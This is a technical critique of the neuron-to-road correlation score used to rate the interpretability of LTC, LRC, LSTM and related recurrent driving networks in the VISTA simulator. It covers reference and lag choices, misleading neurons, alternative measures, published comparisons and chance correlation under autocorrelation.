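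Farsang and colleagues call the reference "road curvature" in their method and "driving trajectory" in their results. A trajectory is a line on a map, but computing a correlation requires a single number at each time step, such as the line's curvature or the car's heading. Which of these is used can greatly change the correlation. On a road that winds evenly from left to right, the heading lags the curvature by a quarter of a cycle, so a neuron whose activity matches the curvature exactly has a correlation of 0 with the heading.

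Farsang and Grosu, by contrast, use the network's own predictions to represent the road, as do Farsang, Neubauer and Grosu. This is convenient because the log already contains a prediction for every time step. But it makes the score partly circular, because the network calculates its predictions from the same neurons that the score evaluates.

A little algebra shows how this works. In a proof about their networks' smoothness, Farsang, Neubauer and Grosu write the output $o$ as a weighted sum of the hidden neurons, $o=\sum_i q_i h_i$. It follows that

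$$\sum_{i} q_i\,\mathrm{Cov}(h_i,o)=\mathrm{Var}(o)$$

If the steering changes at all, the right side is positive, so at least one neuron must correlate with the output, even if the car is driving across a field. No similar constraint requires a neuron to correlate with the road's curvature.

For example, if 19 uncorrelated neurons contribute equally to the output, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{19}$, or 0.23, with the output, even if none of them responds to the road. With 64 such neurons, the correlation is 0.125. Neurons in a real network are correlated with one another, but a larger network may still score lower partly because each neuron contributes a smaller share of the output.

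Using the network's prediction as the reference can also hide bad steering. Suppose the prediction is the road's curvature plus an unrelated weaving motion of equal variance, and every neuron copies the prediction. The network scores 1 when its neurons are correlated with its own prediction, but 0.71 when they are correlated with the road's curvature. The reference also differs between networks, so the scores of two networks on the same road are not directly comparable.

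If a network drives well, the two references should give similar scores. VISTA's recordings include the human driver's curvature, so researchers could compute both scores and report any difference.

### Lag, silent neurons and the output neuron

Neither Farsang and colleagues nor Farsang and Grosu say what time lag they used. The lag matters because engineers often calculate a cross-correlation at several lags, shifting one signal against the other. Neuron B in the example is an exact copy of the reference, one step late, and its correlation at zero lag is 0.5. Comparing each neuron value with the previous reference value raises B's correlation to 1 but lowers A's from 0.99 to 0.59.

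| Choice of lag | Neuron A | Neuron B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.745 |
| One step for both | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| The better lag for each neuron | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.995 |

Lags of this kind are likely in a recurrent network. A neuron with a long time constant responds late, while one that responds to a bend further up the road does so before the car reaches it. If the road completes a left-right cycle every 100 m, a car at 15 m/s takes 6.7 seconds per cycle, and a neuron that copies the curvature one second late has a correlation of only 0.59 with it. Using the best lag for each neuron corrects this, but it can only raise scores, including those of neurons that match the road by chance.

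Some definitions of cross-correlation don't subtract the averages. Under those definitions, neuron A's correlation would be −0.495 instead of −0.99, only because its activity varies around 0.5 rather than 0.

The correlation is undefined for a neuron that stays constant throughout the drive, because the formula divides zero by zero. Suppose 4 of 19 neurons are constant and the other 15 each have a correlation of 0.8. The network's average is 0.80 if the constant neurons are left out and 0.63 if they are counted as zeros.

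Farsang and colleagues average "across all neurons in the network" and count one motor neuron, the output neuron, among the 19 in their NCP. Read literally, the average includes this neuron, although they don't discuss it. Farsang and Grosu also refer to all neurons, but their networks have all-to-all wiring, and they don't specify whether one of the 19 neurons supplies the output or a separate layer combines all 19.

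In ncps, a software library for these networks, the output is the motor neuron's activity after rescaling. The default rescaling is an affine mapping, which multiplies the activity by one number and adds another (Lechner and Hasani, 2022). If the researchers used this code, which isn't stated in either paper, the motor neuron's absolute correlation with the prediction is exactly 1. Including it raises the average only slightly, for example from 0.60 for the other 18 neurons to 0.62 for all 19.

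Very different sets of scores can have the same average. An average of 0.65 could come from 19 neurons at 0.65 each, or from 12 perfect copies of the reference and 7 neurons at 0.05. The papers print a spread beside each average, but a histogram would be clearer. *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks* (2018), which applied test signals to LSTM cells, took this approach and built the full distribution of each measure over all the cells in a network.

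### Neurons with misleading scores

Even after every choice about how to compute it has been made, a neuron's correlation with the road can poorly reflect what the neuron does. Assume that the road's curvature $\kappa$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, so left and right bends are equally common.

**A neuron active only in left bends** might have the activity $\max(\kappa,0)$. Its covariance with the curvature is $\sigma^2/2$, because left bends contribute half the variance. Its own variance is $\sigma^2\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac{1}{2\pi}\right)$, so

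$$\rho=\frac{1/2}{\sqrt{\tfrac12-\tfrac{1}{2\pi}}}\approx 0.86$$

This neuron's activity is the same on a right bend as on a straight road. Its correlation of 0.86 is also the same as that of a neuron that follows bends in both directions but has random noise making up 27% of its variance. The one-sided neuron's correlation depends on the road, and falls towards 0.71 if the route is mostly straight with a few very sharp bends. One-sided neurons can be deliberate, as in the worm circuit of Hasani and colleagues, which uses pairs of sensory neurons, one active for positive values of an input and the other for negative values.

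**A neuron that detects any bend** might have the activity $|\kappa|$. Left bends then contribute positive products and right bends equal negative ones, which cancel to give a correlation of 0. On a circuit with only left bends, the same neuron would score 1. The racing network has three neurons that seem to be of this general type. They are dormant on straights, and their activity rises by more than 1,000% at the apex of a corner. (A percentage rise from almost nothing is easily large, and the paper does not report their correlations with steering.)

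**A neuron that follows lateral offset** can be essential and still score near 0. Suppose the network commands the road's curvature minus 0.004 per metre for every metre that the car is too far left, leaving heading error aside. A car 0.5 m too far left then gets a correction of −0.002 per metre. In ordinary driving, let the curvature have a standard deviation of 0.005 per metre and the offset one of 0.1 m, with no connection between them. The offset neuron's correlation with the road's curvature is 0. Its absolute correlation with the command is

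$$\frac{0.0004}{\sqrt{0.005^2+0.0004^2}}\approx 0.08$$

Without this neuron, nothing in the network would steer the car back once it drifted, but a recording of an ordinary drive gives little sign of this. If the car habitually cuts corners, its offset varies with the bends, and the neuron's correlation with the road is higher for a reason unrelated to recovery.

Some neurons in these networks respond to the car's position. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) plots one NCP neuron's response against lateral offset and heading error, and finds that the neuron has developed finer control for when the car is to the right of the lane centre, which a correlation with curvature would not reveal.

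If all 19 neurons in a network are copies of its output, each neuron's correlation with the prediction is 1, so the network gets the highest possible score, 1. But the network contains only one signal, so the 19 neurons reveal no more than the steering command does. The command can also be wrong. If all 19 neurons were active only in left bends, the output would be too, and the network would fail to steer in every right bend but still score 1 on a replay of recorded images. Pomerleau deliberately trained a network with the same fault, but with left and right swapped.

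Less extreme networks have the same problem. If two neurons each have an absolute correlation of $a$ with the reference, the absolute correlation between them is at least $2a^2-1$. At $a=0.95$ this is about 0.8, so if all of a network's neurons score this high, they are near-copies of one another. A controller that represents bends, offset and heading in separate neurons cannot score close to 1, although its neurons might be easier to understand.

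### Why the researchers use it

The score suits the purpose of the researchers' activity maps. If most of the 19 neurons change smoothly with the bends, a person can follow the controller's state by eye and would notice a strange change on a straight stretch. A neuron whose activity looks scattered along the same road is harder to follow, whatever its function, and usually has a low correlation.

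Farsang and Grosu also argue for keeping the network small. When they added neurons to the simpler types of network, so that each type had about the same number of trainable parameters, the networks became less interpretable. They explain that having fewer neurons forces the network to learn more meaningful features per neuron. That may be right, but a drop in average correlation would not establish it, because network size affects correlations with the output. A larger network may also contain useful neurons whose activity is unrelated to bends.

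Both papers use other measures alongside the score. Farsang and Grosu call determining interpretability "a tricky matter" and want a network to be accurate as well as interpretable. They report its errors on held-out recordings and examine its saliency maps. To test the maps' robustness, they compare maps made with and without noise in the camera image, using the structural similarity index, which equals 1 for identical maps. Farsang and colleagues add the crash rate and the smoothness of the steering, which they measure by its maximum rate of change.

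These other measures would expose the worst cases above. For example, a network that ignored right bends would have a large error and would crash in closed loop. The measures help much less in choosing between two networks that both drive well. One may score higher because its neurons duplicate one another, and the other may score lower because some of its neurons follow the car's offset.

### Other ways to measure the match

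Rank correlation replaces each value with its rank, from lowest to highest, and then correlates the ranks. It suits neurons that level off in sharp bends, because it equals 1 whenever one value always rises with the other. It does not solve the problem of one-sided neurons. The left-bend neuron's rank correlation is 0.94, even higher than its ordinary correlation.

Mutual information measures how much knowing the neuron's activity reduces uncertainty about the curvature. It is zero only if the two are unrelated, so it can pick up a neuron that responds to bends in either direction. Suppose left bends, straights and right bends each make up a third of the drive. Identifying the type of road then takes 1.58 bits of information. A neuron that is on only in left bends supplies 0.92 bits, and so does a neuron that is on in any bend. If left bends, straights and right bends are coded as 1, 0 and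 −1, the first neuron's correlation with the road is 0.87 and the second's is 0. The practical drawbacks are that researchers have to divide continuous activity into bins or estimate its distribution, and that short recordings tend to make the information look greater than it is.

A regression on several road variables can also account for a neuron that follows the car's position. It fits each neuron's activity with an equation such as

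$$x_t=b_0+b_1\kappa_t+b_2|\kappa_t|+b_3 y_t+b_4\theta_t+e_t$$

where $y_t$ is the lateral offset, $\theta_t$ the heading error and $e_t$ the part that the equation leaves unexplained. The share of variance explained, $R^2$, measures the overall fit, and the coefficients $b_1$ to $b_4$ indicate which variables the neuron follows. (A probe works in the other direction, estimating a road variable from the neurons.)

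The table compares the measures for idealised, noise-free neurons on the road with normally distributed curvature, with offset again unrelated to the bends.

| Neuron follows | Absolute correlation | Absolute rank correlation | Mutual information with curvature | $R^2$ of the regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 1 | 1 | above zero | 1 |
| Left bends only | 0.86 | 0.94 | above zero | 1 |
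| Any bend | 0 | 0 | above zero | 1 |
| Lateral offset | 0 | 0 | zero | 1 |

The regression does best here because its equation happens to contain the right variables. In real recordings, each of those variables would also have to vary enough. A competent policy keeps offset and heading error small, and the two tend to change together as the car corrects itself, so their coefficients would be uncertain. Starting the simulated car at different offsets and headings, on both straights and bends, would provide this variation.

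## Simulator experiments comparing network types

TU Wien researchers led the two main studies that compare network types by correlation score, both in the VISTA simulator. In 2024, Farsang and colleagues varied the neurons' equation and their wiring. In 2026, Farsang and Grosu kept the wiring fixed and compared nine kinds of neuron. Both studies conclude that neurons whose speed of response depends on the input are easier to interpret. The scores mostly support this, but networks with higher scores do not always drive better.

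### Two kinds of neuron and two wirings

The 2020 car study compared 19 LTC neurons in NCP wiring with 64 CT-RNN neurons wired all-to-all. Because the networks differed in equation, wiring and size, the study could not show which difference made the NCP more robust. Farsang and colleagues added three of the missing combinations.

| Network | Neurons | Connections | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
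| LTC, NCP | 19 | 444 | 1,833 |
| LTC, all-to-all | 19 | 1,577 | 6,365 |
| CT-RNN, NCP | 19 | 444 | 482 |
| CT-RNN, NCP | 64 | 1,700 | 1,828 |
| CT-RNN, all-to-all | 64 | 8,192 | 8,320 |

The two 19-neuron NCPs have the same wiring, but the CT-RNN version has about a quarter of the parameters because its connections are simpler. The 64-neuron NCP, with 42 interneurons, 21 command neurons and 1 motor neuron, compensates for this by having almost exactly as many parameters as the 19-neuron LTC version.

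The researchers trained five networks of each type on summer and winter recordings. They randomly changed the brightness, contrast and colour saturation of the training images, but did not add the kind of noise they used in the tests. Each type then drove 125 closed-loop runs per season without noise, 125 with noise of variance 0.1 in the camera images, and 125 with variance 0.2. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road. The paper does not specify how the runs were divided among the five networks.

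In the following table, each pair of numbers gives summer first and winter second.

| Network | Correlation score | Crashes, noise 0.1 | Crashes, noise 0.2 | Validation error | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTC, NCP, 19 | 0.662 / 0.636 | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1% | 0.173 | 0.011 |
| LTC, all-to-all, 19 | 0.661 / 0.698 | 0% / 0% | 18% / 2% | 0.200 | 0.010 |
| CT-RNN, NCP, 19 | 0.649 / 0.630 | 0% / 0% | 20% / 8% | 0.174 | 0.015 |
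| CT-RNN, NCP, 64 | 0.568 / 0.524 | 0% / 0% | 5% / 3% | 0.163 | 0.012 |
| CT-RNN, all-to-all, 64 | 0.395 / 0.321 | 9% / 6% | 68% / 25% | 0.219 | 0.018 |

The weighted error counts sharp bends more heavily. Without noise, only the all-to-all CT-RNN crashed, in 2% of its winter runs.

That network had the lowest scores, the highest errors and the most crashes, so the measures agree in its case. Its wiring seems to be the reason for these poor results, because the 64-neuron NCP has the same number of neurons and the same equation but scored 0.568 in summer, compared with 0.395, and crashed far less often.

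Wiring had no such effect on the LTC's score. The all-to-all version matched the NCP in summer and scored higher in winter, but its saliency maps were less focused on the road than the NCP's. The two measures of interpretability therefore give different results for this network. The paper concludes that NCP wiring works better with both kinds of neuron, but this does not hold for the correlation score.

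### A lower score and fewer crashes

The 64-neuron NCP is the clearest case of a network that scored lower but crashed less often. Its score was below that of the 19-neuron CT-RNN with the same wiring in both seasons (0.568 against 0.649 in summer), but under strong noise it crashed in 5% of summer runs, compared with 20% for the CT-RNN. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for this difference of 15 percentage points is about 7 to 23, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

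The comparison with the 19-neuron LTC is less clear. The two networks have nearly equal numbers of parameters, and the LTC had the higher correlation score. Under strong noise, the LTC crashed more often in summer (11% against 5%) but less often in winter (1% against 3%). With 125 runs each, neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. At equal capacity, the evidence in favor of the LTC is therefore its correlation score and smoother steering.

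A network that steers smoothly without noise can also crash often when noise is added. Farsang and colleagues found that the all-to-all CT-RNN and the all-to-all LTC tied for the smoothest steering in summer without noise, with a maximum rate of change of 0.0076. Under strong noise, the CT-RNN crashed in 68% of summer runs.

### How an LRC neuron works

The LRC, the liquid-resistance liquid-capacitance network, is at the centre of the 2026 comparison. Its neurons follow

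$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\varepsilon_i\left[-S(f_i)\,x_i+\tanh(u_i)\,e_i\right]$$

where $x_i$ is the neuron's activity and $S$ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The expression in brackets is an LTC with limits on its size. The term $S(f_i)$ controls how fast the activity leaks away, $\tanh(u_i)$ controls how hard the inputs push it up or down, and $e_i$ is a learned level. Both $f_i$ and $u_i$ are sums over the incoming connections:

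$$f_i=g_i+\sum_j g_{ji}\,S(a_{ji}y_j+b_{ji}),\qquad u_i=g_i+\sum_j k_{ji}\,S(a_{ji}y_j+b_{ji})$$

Here $y_j$ is an image feature or another neuron's activity, $g_i$ is the strength of the neuron's own leak, and $g_{ji}$ and $k_{ji}$ are connection strengths. The leak changes with the input because $f_i$ does. The LTC already has this "liquid resistance".

The LRC adds the factor $\varepsilon_i$, called the elastance. It is the reciprocal of capacitance, which in an electrical circuit determines how much charge is needed to change a voltage. The elastance lies between 0 and 1 and depends on a weighted sum of its own:

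$$\varepsilon_i=S(w_i+c_i)-S(w_i-c_i),\qquad w_i=\sum_j o_{ji}y_j+p_i$$

with learned values $o_{ji}$, $p_i$ and $c_i$. With $c_i=2$, the elastance is 0.76 when $w_i=0$ and falls to 0.12 when $w_i$ reaches 4 or −4.

If the inputs stay constant, the elastance affects how fast the neuron responds but not where its activity settles. Suppose $S(f_i)=0.5$ and $\tanh(u_i)e_i=0.4$, so the activity settles at $0.4/0.5=0.8$. With an elastance of 1, the time constant is 2 time steps, and a neuron starting from 0 reaches 0.4 after one step. With an elastance of 0.1, the time constant is 20 steps and the neuron reaches only 0.04. (These one-step values use the simplest solver, which the LRC networks use as well.)

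Farsang, Neubauer and Grosu prove that for any network of LTC neurons with these limits, some LRC network has a smaller upper bound on how sharply its output can change. They do this by keeping the original parameters and choosing a suitable elastance. The proof does not guarantee that training will find such an elastance, but their measurements suggest that it does. The trained LRC networks had a maximum rate of change of 0.0043, compared with 0.0090 for the LTC. They also reached their best validation error after about 22 passes through the data, compared with 52 for the LTC, and each pass took 4 minutes rather than 10.

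### One curve per neuron or one per connection

Farsang and Grosu also vary how a neuron's activity reaches other neurons. With synaptic activation, each connection has its own curve, with slope $a_{ji}$ and position $b_{ji}$, as in the equations above. With neural activation, all connections leaving neuron $j$ share one curve, with slope $a_j$ and position $b_j$, and differ only in strength.

Each of the 19 neurons in the all-to-all LTC of 2024 receives 64 image features and the activities of all 19 neurons, which makes $19\times 83=1{,}577$ connections. Synaptic activation requires a curve for each connection, whereas neural activation would require only 83 curves.

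For example, suppose a neuron's activity rises gradually through a left bend. With synaptic activation, the neuron can switch on one receiving neuron at the start of the bend and another only near the sharpest point. With neural activation, both receive the same curve, scaled up or down. To check whether a network with synaptic activation would learn the same curve for every connection from a neuron, the researchers examined one neuron and found that its connections had learned different curves.

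The researchers consider synaptic activation better for interpretability. But it makes a neuron's activity trace less informative about its effects, because the same activity can affect different receiving neurons differently. The correlation score uses only the activity, so it does not capture these differences.

Combining the options gives six of the nine kinds of neuron in the comparison:

| Neuron | Leak | Elastance | Activation |
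|---|---|---|---|
| CT-RNN | fixed | none | neural |
| LTC | depends on input | none | synaptic |
| LC-NA | fixed | yes | neural |
| LC-SA | fixed | yes | synaptic |
| LRC-NA | depends on input | yes | neural |
| LRC-SA | depends on input | yes | synaptic |

The other three are standard units from machine learning. The LSTM has three gates and a separate memory cell, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) has two gates, and the minimal gated unit (MGU) has one.

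### Nine kinds of neuron in the same wiring

Each network had 19 neurons wired all-to-all. Farsang and Grosu trained each type three times, for 100 passes through the data, and kept the version with the lowest validation error. They then recorded each network driving 1 km in each season and computed the scores from these recordings, using the network's own steering predictions as a proxy for the road.

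| Neuron | Summer score | Winter score | Validation error | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.450 ± 0.282 | 0.434 ± 0.285 | 0.145 | 0.011 |
| GRU | 0.395 ± 0.269 | 0.368 ± 0.274 | 0.146 | 0.012 |
| MGU | 0.383 ± 0.253 | 0.411 ± 0.269 | 0.145 | 0.013 |
| CT-RNN | 0.390 ± 0.267 | 0.315 ± 0.243 | 0.218 | 0.018 |
| LTC | 0.666 ± 0.296 | 0.662 ± 0.274 | 0.181 | 0.010 |
| LC-NA | 0.477 ± 0.243 | 0.428 ± 0.254 | 0.173 | 0.015 |
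| LC-SA | 0.462 ± 0.273 | 0.533 ± 0.246 | 0.163 | 0.015 |
| LRC-NA | 0.652 ± 0.293 | 0.693 ± 0.292 | 0.139 | 0.011 |
| LRC-SA | 0.645 ± 0.321 | 0.766 ± 0.243 | 0.142 | 0.011 |

The LTC has the highest summer score of all nine models, which contradicts the claim in the caption to the scores that the two LRCs have "more than 1.5x better correlations compared to the other models". In summer, the LRCs exceed only the GRU, MGU and CT-RNN by a factor of 1.5. In winter, they exceed all but the LTC and the LC-SA by that much. Wizwand's leaderboard *Lane-Keeping on VISTA simulator (Winter)* ranks the nine by winter score alone, with the LRC-SA first and the LTC third. Ranking them by summer score would swap the two.

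Pairs of neurons that differ in only one ingredient give a better idea of what matters:

| Ingredient added | From → to | Change in summer | Change in winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-dependent leak | LC-NA → LRC-NA | +0.175 | +0.265 |
| Input-dependent leak | LC-SA → LRC-SA | +0.183 | +0.233 |
| Elastance | CT-RNN → LC-NA | +0.087 | +0.113 |
| Elastance | LTC → LRC-SA | −0.021 | +0.104 |
| Synaptic activation | LC-NA → LC-SA | −0.015 | +0.105 |
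| Synaptic activation | LRC-NA → LRC-SA | −0.007 | +0.073 |

The input-dependent leak gives the largest increase in every case. Elastance helps the CT-RNN somewhat, but makes little difference to the LTC in summer. Synaptic activation seems to help only in winter. This fits the researchers' remark that the smooth activity of the LTC and LRC neurons is probably due to liquid resistance. It fits less well with their claim in the abstract that liquid capacitance produces interpretable behaviour in all-to-all networks, because the LTC has no liquid capacitance and had already scored 0.661 and 0.698 in all-to-all wiring in 2024.

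The LTC's results from the two studies also give a rough idea of how repeatable the scores are. Its summer score barely changed, from 0.661 to 0.666, but its winter score fell by 0.036, from 0.698 to 0.662. That drop is larger than the 0.031 winter difference between the LTC and the LRC-NA in 2026.

The score depends heavily on the shape of the elastance. Farsang, Neubauer and Grosu also tested an asymmetric version, $\varepsilon_i=S(w_i)$, which approaches 1 for large positive $w_i$ instead of falling on both sides. In a network of the same size, it scored 0.500 in summer and 0.533 in winter, well below the LTC in either study, so having both liquid factors is not enough for a high score. Their symmetric version has the same scores, spreads and errors as the LRC-SA in the 2026 comparison, so the two papers presumably report the same trained networks. If so, the highest winter score comes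 from one set of three training runs, not two.

### What the ± values could mean

Neither comparison defines the ± values beside its scores. They could describe how much the individual neurons' correlations vary, or how much the network averages vary between training runs.

The reported standard deviations more plausibly describe variation among neurons than among training runs. Nearly all of them lie between 0.24 and 0.32, close to the 0.29 expected if absolute correlations were spread evenly between 0 and 1. It would be odd for training runs to vary this much in all nine rows, especially as the validation errors from the same networks vary by only a few per cent. If the values do describe neurons, even the high-scoring networks contain neurons whose activity hardly follows the road.

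The conclusions depend on what the ± values represent. The summer scores of the LRC-SA (0.645) and the LSTM (0.450) differ by 0.195. If the ± values are standard deviations over three runs, the standard error of this difference is about 0.25, and the result is consistent with no difference. If they are standard deviations over 57 independent neurons (three networks of 19), the standard error is about 0.06 and the difference is clear. But the second calculation underestimates the standard error, because neurons in one network feed into one another and some may be near-copies, so they are not independent.

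Publishing the three network averages for each type would remove the ambiguity, but three runs are few. If the two types did not differ, all three LRC-SA networks would still score higher than all three LSTM networks by chance in 1 of 20 cases.

### Do more neurons lower the score?

Farsang and Grosu gave every network 19 neurons, even though an LRC-SA neuron has more parameters than an LSTM or GRU neuron. They didn't give the simpler types more neurons to compensate, because that had made them less interpretable.

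The preprint gives no scores for the larger networks, but Farsang, Neubauer and Grosu had used 23 LSTM, 28 GRU and 38 MGU neurons on the same task. Together with the 2024 study, this allows five comparisons between smaller and larger networks:

| Neuron and wiring | Neurons | Summer score | Winter score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, all-to-all | 19 → 23 | 0.450 → 0.400 | 0.434 → 0.450 |
| GRU, all-to-all | 19 → 28 | 0.395 → 0.363 | 0.368 → 0.389 |
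| MGU, all-to-all | 19 → 38 | 0.383 → 0.317 | 0.411 → 0.308 |
| CT-RNN, all-to-all | 19 → 64 | 0.390 → 0.395 | 0.315 → 0.321 |
| CT-RNN, NCP | 19 → 64 | 0.649 → 0.568 | 0.630 → 0.524 |

The score fell in six of the ten cases and rose in four. The results for the MGU and the CT-RNN with NCP wiring support the finding, but more than tripling the size of the all-to-all CT-RNN made almost no difference. Every row except the last combines results from different papers, so small changes may come from the training runs rather than the number of neurons.

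The 19-neuron all-to-all CT-RNN scores as low as the 64-neuron version in the 2024 study, which did not test the smaller network. The wiring is therefore a better explanation for the low score than the number of neurons.

Where the score fell, it is unclear whether the neurons became less meaningful, because network size alone can affect the score. In the one comparison from a single study, the larger network drove better under noise and was the safer of the two in these tests, even though adding neurons made it less interpretable if "interpretable" just means that most of the traces resemble the road.

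### Saliency maps and their stability under noise

Both comparisons supplement the score with saliency maps, which they make with a method called VisualBackProp. It works backwards through the convolutional layers:

1. For each layer, average all the feature maps into a single map, which is bright wherever the layer responded strongly.
2. Enlarge the deepest layer's map to the size of the one before it, and multiply the two point by point.
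3. Repeat this with each earlier layer until the map has the size of the camera image.

A region stays bright only if every layer responded to it. Farsang and colleagues take absolute values at the end because the network shifts the input pixel values, so both positive and negative values can be important.

This calculation does not use the 19 recurrent neurons. Two networks with the same convolutional layers would give the same map for the same image, even if one had LTC neurons and the other CT-RNN neurons. The maps differ between network types because the recurrent neurons affect how the convolutional layers learn. A bright region could also contain information that the recurrent neurons do not use. The maps and the correlation score therefore describe different parts of the network, which may be why they give conflicting results for the all-to-all LTC.

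The researchers measure how stable the maps are under noise with the structural similarity index (SSIM), whose usual formula for two images $a$ and $b$ is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{2\mu_a\mu_b+C_1}{\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{ab}+C_2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2}$$

where $\mu$ is the average brightness, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. The first fraction compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. If noise doubled every value in a map, each fraction would be about 0.8 and the index would be 0.64, although the same regions would still stand out.

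In the 2024 comparison, the LTC in NCP wiring had the most stable maps. In 2026, Farsang and Grosu compared 1,600 pairs of maps per season and found that the LRCs' maps were the most stable. The LRC-SA was best in summer and about as stable as the LRC-NA in winter. The two LC types were no more stable than the standard units.

A network's maps can be stable without highlighting the relevant parts of the image. A network that always highlighted the trees beside the road, for example, would have an index of 1. The researchers check for this by inspecting the maps. In summer, the LSTM's maps included irrelevant parts of the image and the LC maps included the sides of the picture, while most of the others concentrated on the road. In winter, attention moved to the edges of the road, and the LSTM, GRU and MGU highlighted unimportant areas beyond them.

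### The score, open-loop error and crashes

In 2026, the LSTM had a lower validation error than the LTC (0.145 against 0.181) but a much lower score. Across all nine network types, the correlation between validation error and the score averaged over the seasons is only −0.32, and it changes to about 0.05 without the CT-RNN, which did badly on both. The score correlates more strongly with the weighted error (−0.64), perhaps because both depend heavily on what happens in bends. With only nine types, two unrelated measures would show a correlation at least this strong about 6% of the time.

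A weak relationship with open-loop error would be acceptable if the score predicted closed-loop driving. The 2026 comparison has no crash rates, but Farsang, Neubauer and Grosu report them for a similar set of networks, averaged over three training runs:

| Neuron | Neurons | Score, summer / winter | Validation error | Crashes, noise 0.1 | Crashes, noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRC, symmetric | 19 | 0.645 / 0.766 | 0.142 | 0% | 30% |
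| LRC, asymmetric | 19 | 0.500 / 0.533 | 0.154 | 0% | 20% |
| LSTM | 23 | 0.400 / 0.450 | 0.139 | 0% | 48% |
| GRU | 28 | 0.363 / 0.389 | 0.145 | 13% | 77% |
| MGU | 38 | 0.317 / 0.308 | 0.139 | 27% | 82% |

The simulator comparison is the best evidence for the score. Networks with higher scores generally crashed less, while validation error did not predict crashes. The MGU tied for the lowest error but crashed the most, and the asymmetric LRC had the highest error but crashed the least. Only the two LRCs depart from the order the score predicts, and the difference between their crash rates means little because each has a ± value of more than 20 percentage points.

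However, this agreement could have a common cause. LRC neurons can respond slowly, which would average out frame-to-frame noise and so prevent some crashes. It would also smooth their traces, and smoother traces may score higher regardless of what the neurons represent. The rows of this table differ in neuron type, and therefore in speed of response. The two CT-RNNs in NCP wiring share the same equation, and the one with the higher score crashed more.

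To test whether the score helps predict crashes once network type and size are known, researchers could train many networks of one type and size from different random starting weights and check whether those with higher scores crash less. The five networks of each type from 2024 could provide a first test if their individual scores and crash counts were available.

### Replication outside the group

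No independent group seems to have replicated these scores. Radu Grosu and Mónika Farsang co-wrote all three papers that report them. *Liquid Capacitance-Extended Neural Circuits* (Farsang and Grosu, 2025) is a one-page conference abstract that presented the same nine-neuron comparison earlier, so it is not a separate test.

Related studies measure other things. *FLUID* (2026) introduces a continuous-time version of the transformer and compares its lane keeping with that of other networks in the Udacity driving simulator and the CarRacing game. In Udacity, the new network's average squared steering error was 0.0174, close to the 0.0179 of Performer, an existing transformer. For CarRacing, the paper presents each network's position error, actions along the track, saliency maps and a noise test. *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing*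 also correlates a racing network's two hidden layers with each other, but it uses all its correlations to explain that one network, not to rank several types.

Outside driving, *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* (2025) compares an LTC with an LSTM on artificial sequences with added noise. The LTC seemed better suited to the noisy task, but according to the paper, a fuller comparison would need numerical measures and several noise settings.

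## How much correlation would appear by chance

Judging a correlation score of 0.65 requires knowing what the score would be if the neurons were unrelated to the road. It would still be above zero, because two unrelated recordings almost never have a correlation of exactly 0, and the score averages absolute values, so positive and negative chance correlations do not cancel. With 1,600 independent measurements, the average chance correlation would be only 0.02 in absolute value. But successive frames of a drive are far from independent, which makes large chance correlations much more common.

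### Why slow signals match by accident

In the classic example, from the statistician Yule (1926), the proportion of marriages held in the Church of England had a correlation of 0.95 with the death rate between 1866 and 1911. Both series mostly fell over those years, so the 46 yearly values are weaker evidence of a link than they seem. Any two series that each drift in one direction will correlate strongly, positively or negatively. Yule called such results nonsense correlations, and remarked that with "a little ingenuity and goodwill" people can rationalise almost anything.

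The same can happen in a drive. Suppose a road bends gently left for its first half and gently right for its second, and the first half runs through a forest. The activity of a neuron that responds to the darkness under the trees will correlate closely with the curvature, but only on this road. Having 1,600 frames does not make such a coincidence less likely, because the curvature and the scenery each changed only once.

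Statisticians measure this slowness by a signal's autocorrelation, which is its correlation with a delayed copy of itself. The simplest model of a slow signal is a first-order autoregressive series, in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a random disturbance:

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+e_t$$

The fraction $a$ is the signal's persistence. The signal's autocorrelation after $k$ frames is $a^k$, so it falls to 37% after about 10 frames with $a=0.9$ and after about 100 with $a=0.99$. If 1,600 frames cover 1 km, these are distances of roughly 6 m and 62 m, and the second is closer to the length of an ordinary bend.

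### Calculating the chance level

Take two unrelated series with persistence $a$ and $b$, each $n$ frames long. The variance of their measured correlation $r$ is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)\approx\frac{1}{n}\Bigl(1+2\sum_{k\ge 1}a^k b^k\Bigr)=\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+ab}{1-ab}$$

For independent measurements the variance would be $1/n$. The $n$ frames therefore contain only as much information as

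$$N=n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}$$

independent measurements. This number is the effective sample size. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, trace the formula to a 1935 paper by the statistician Bartlett.

For long recordings, the correlation of two such series follows a normal distribution with mean zero, a result that *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) describes as well known. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is about 0.8 standard deviations, so

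$$E|r|\approx\frac{0.8}{\sqrt N}$$

The table applies this to 1,600 frames.

| Persistence of the reference | Persistence of the neuron | Effective sample size | Expected absolute correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 168 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 92 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 16 | 0.20 |
| 0.995 | 0.995 | 8 | 0.28 |

These values are illustrative. Farsang and Grosu used 1,600 image pairs per season for their saliency maps, but they do not give the number of time steps in the 1 km drives their scores are based on, or the persistence of any signal. The formula is also only rough when the effective sample size is as low as 8.

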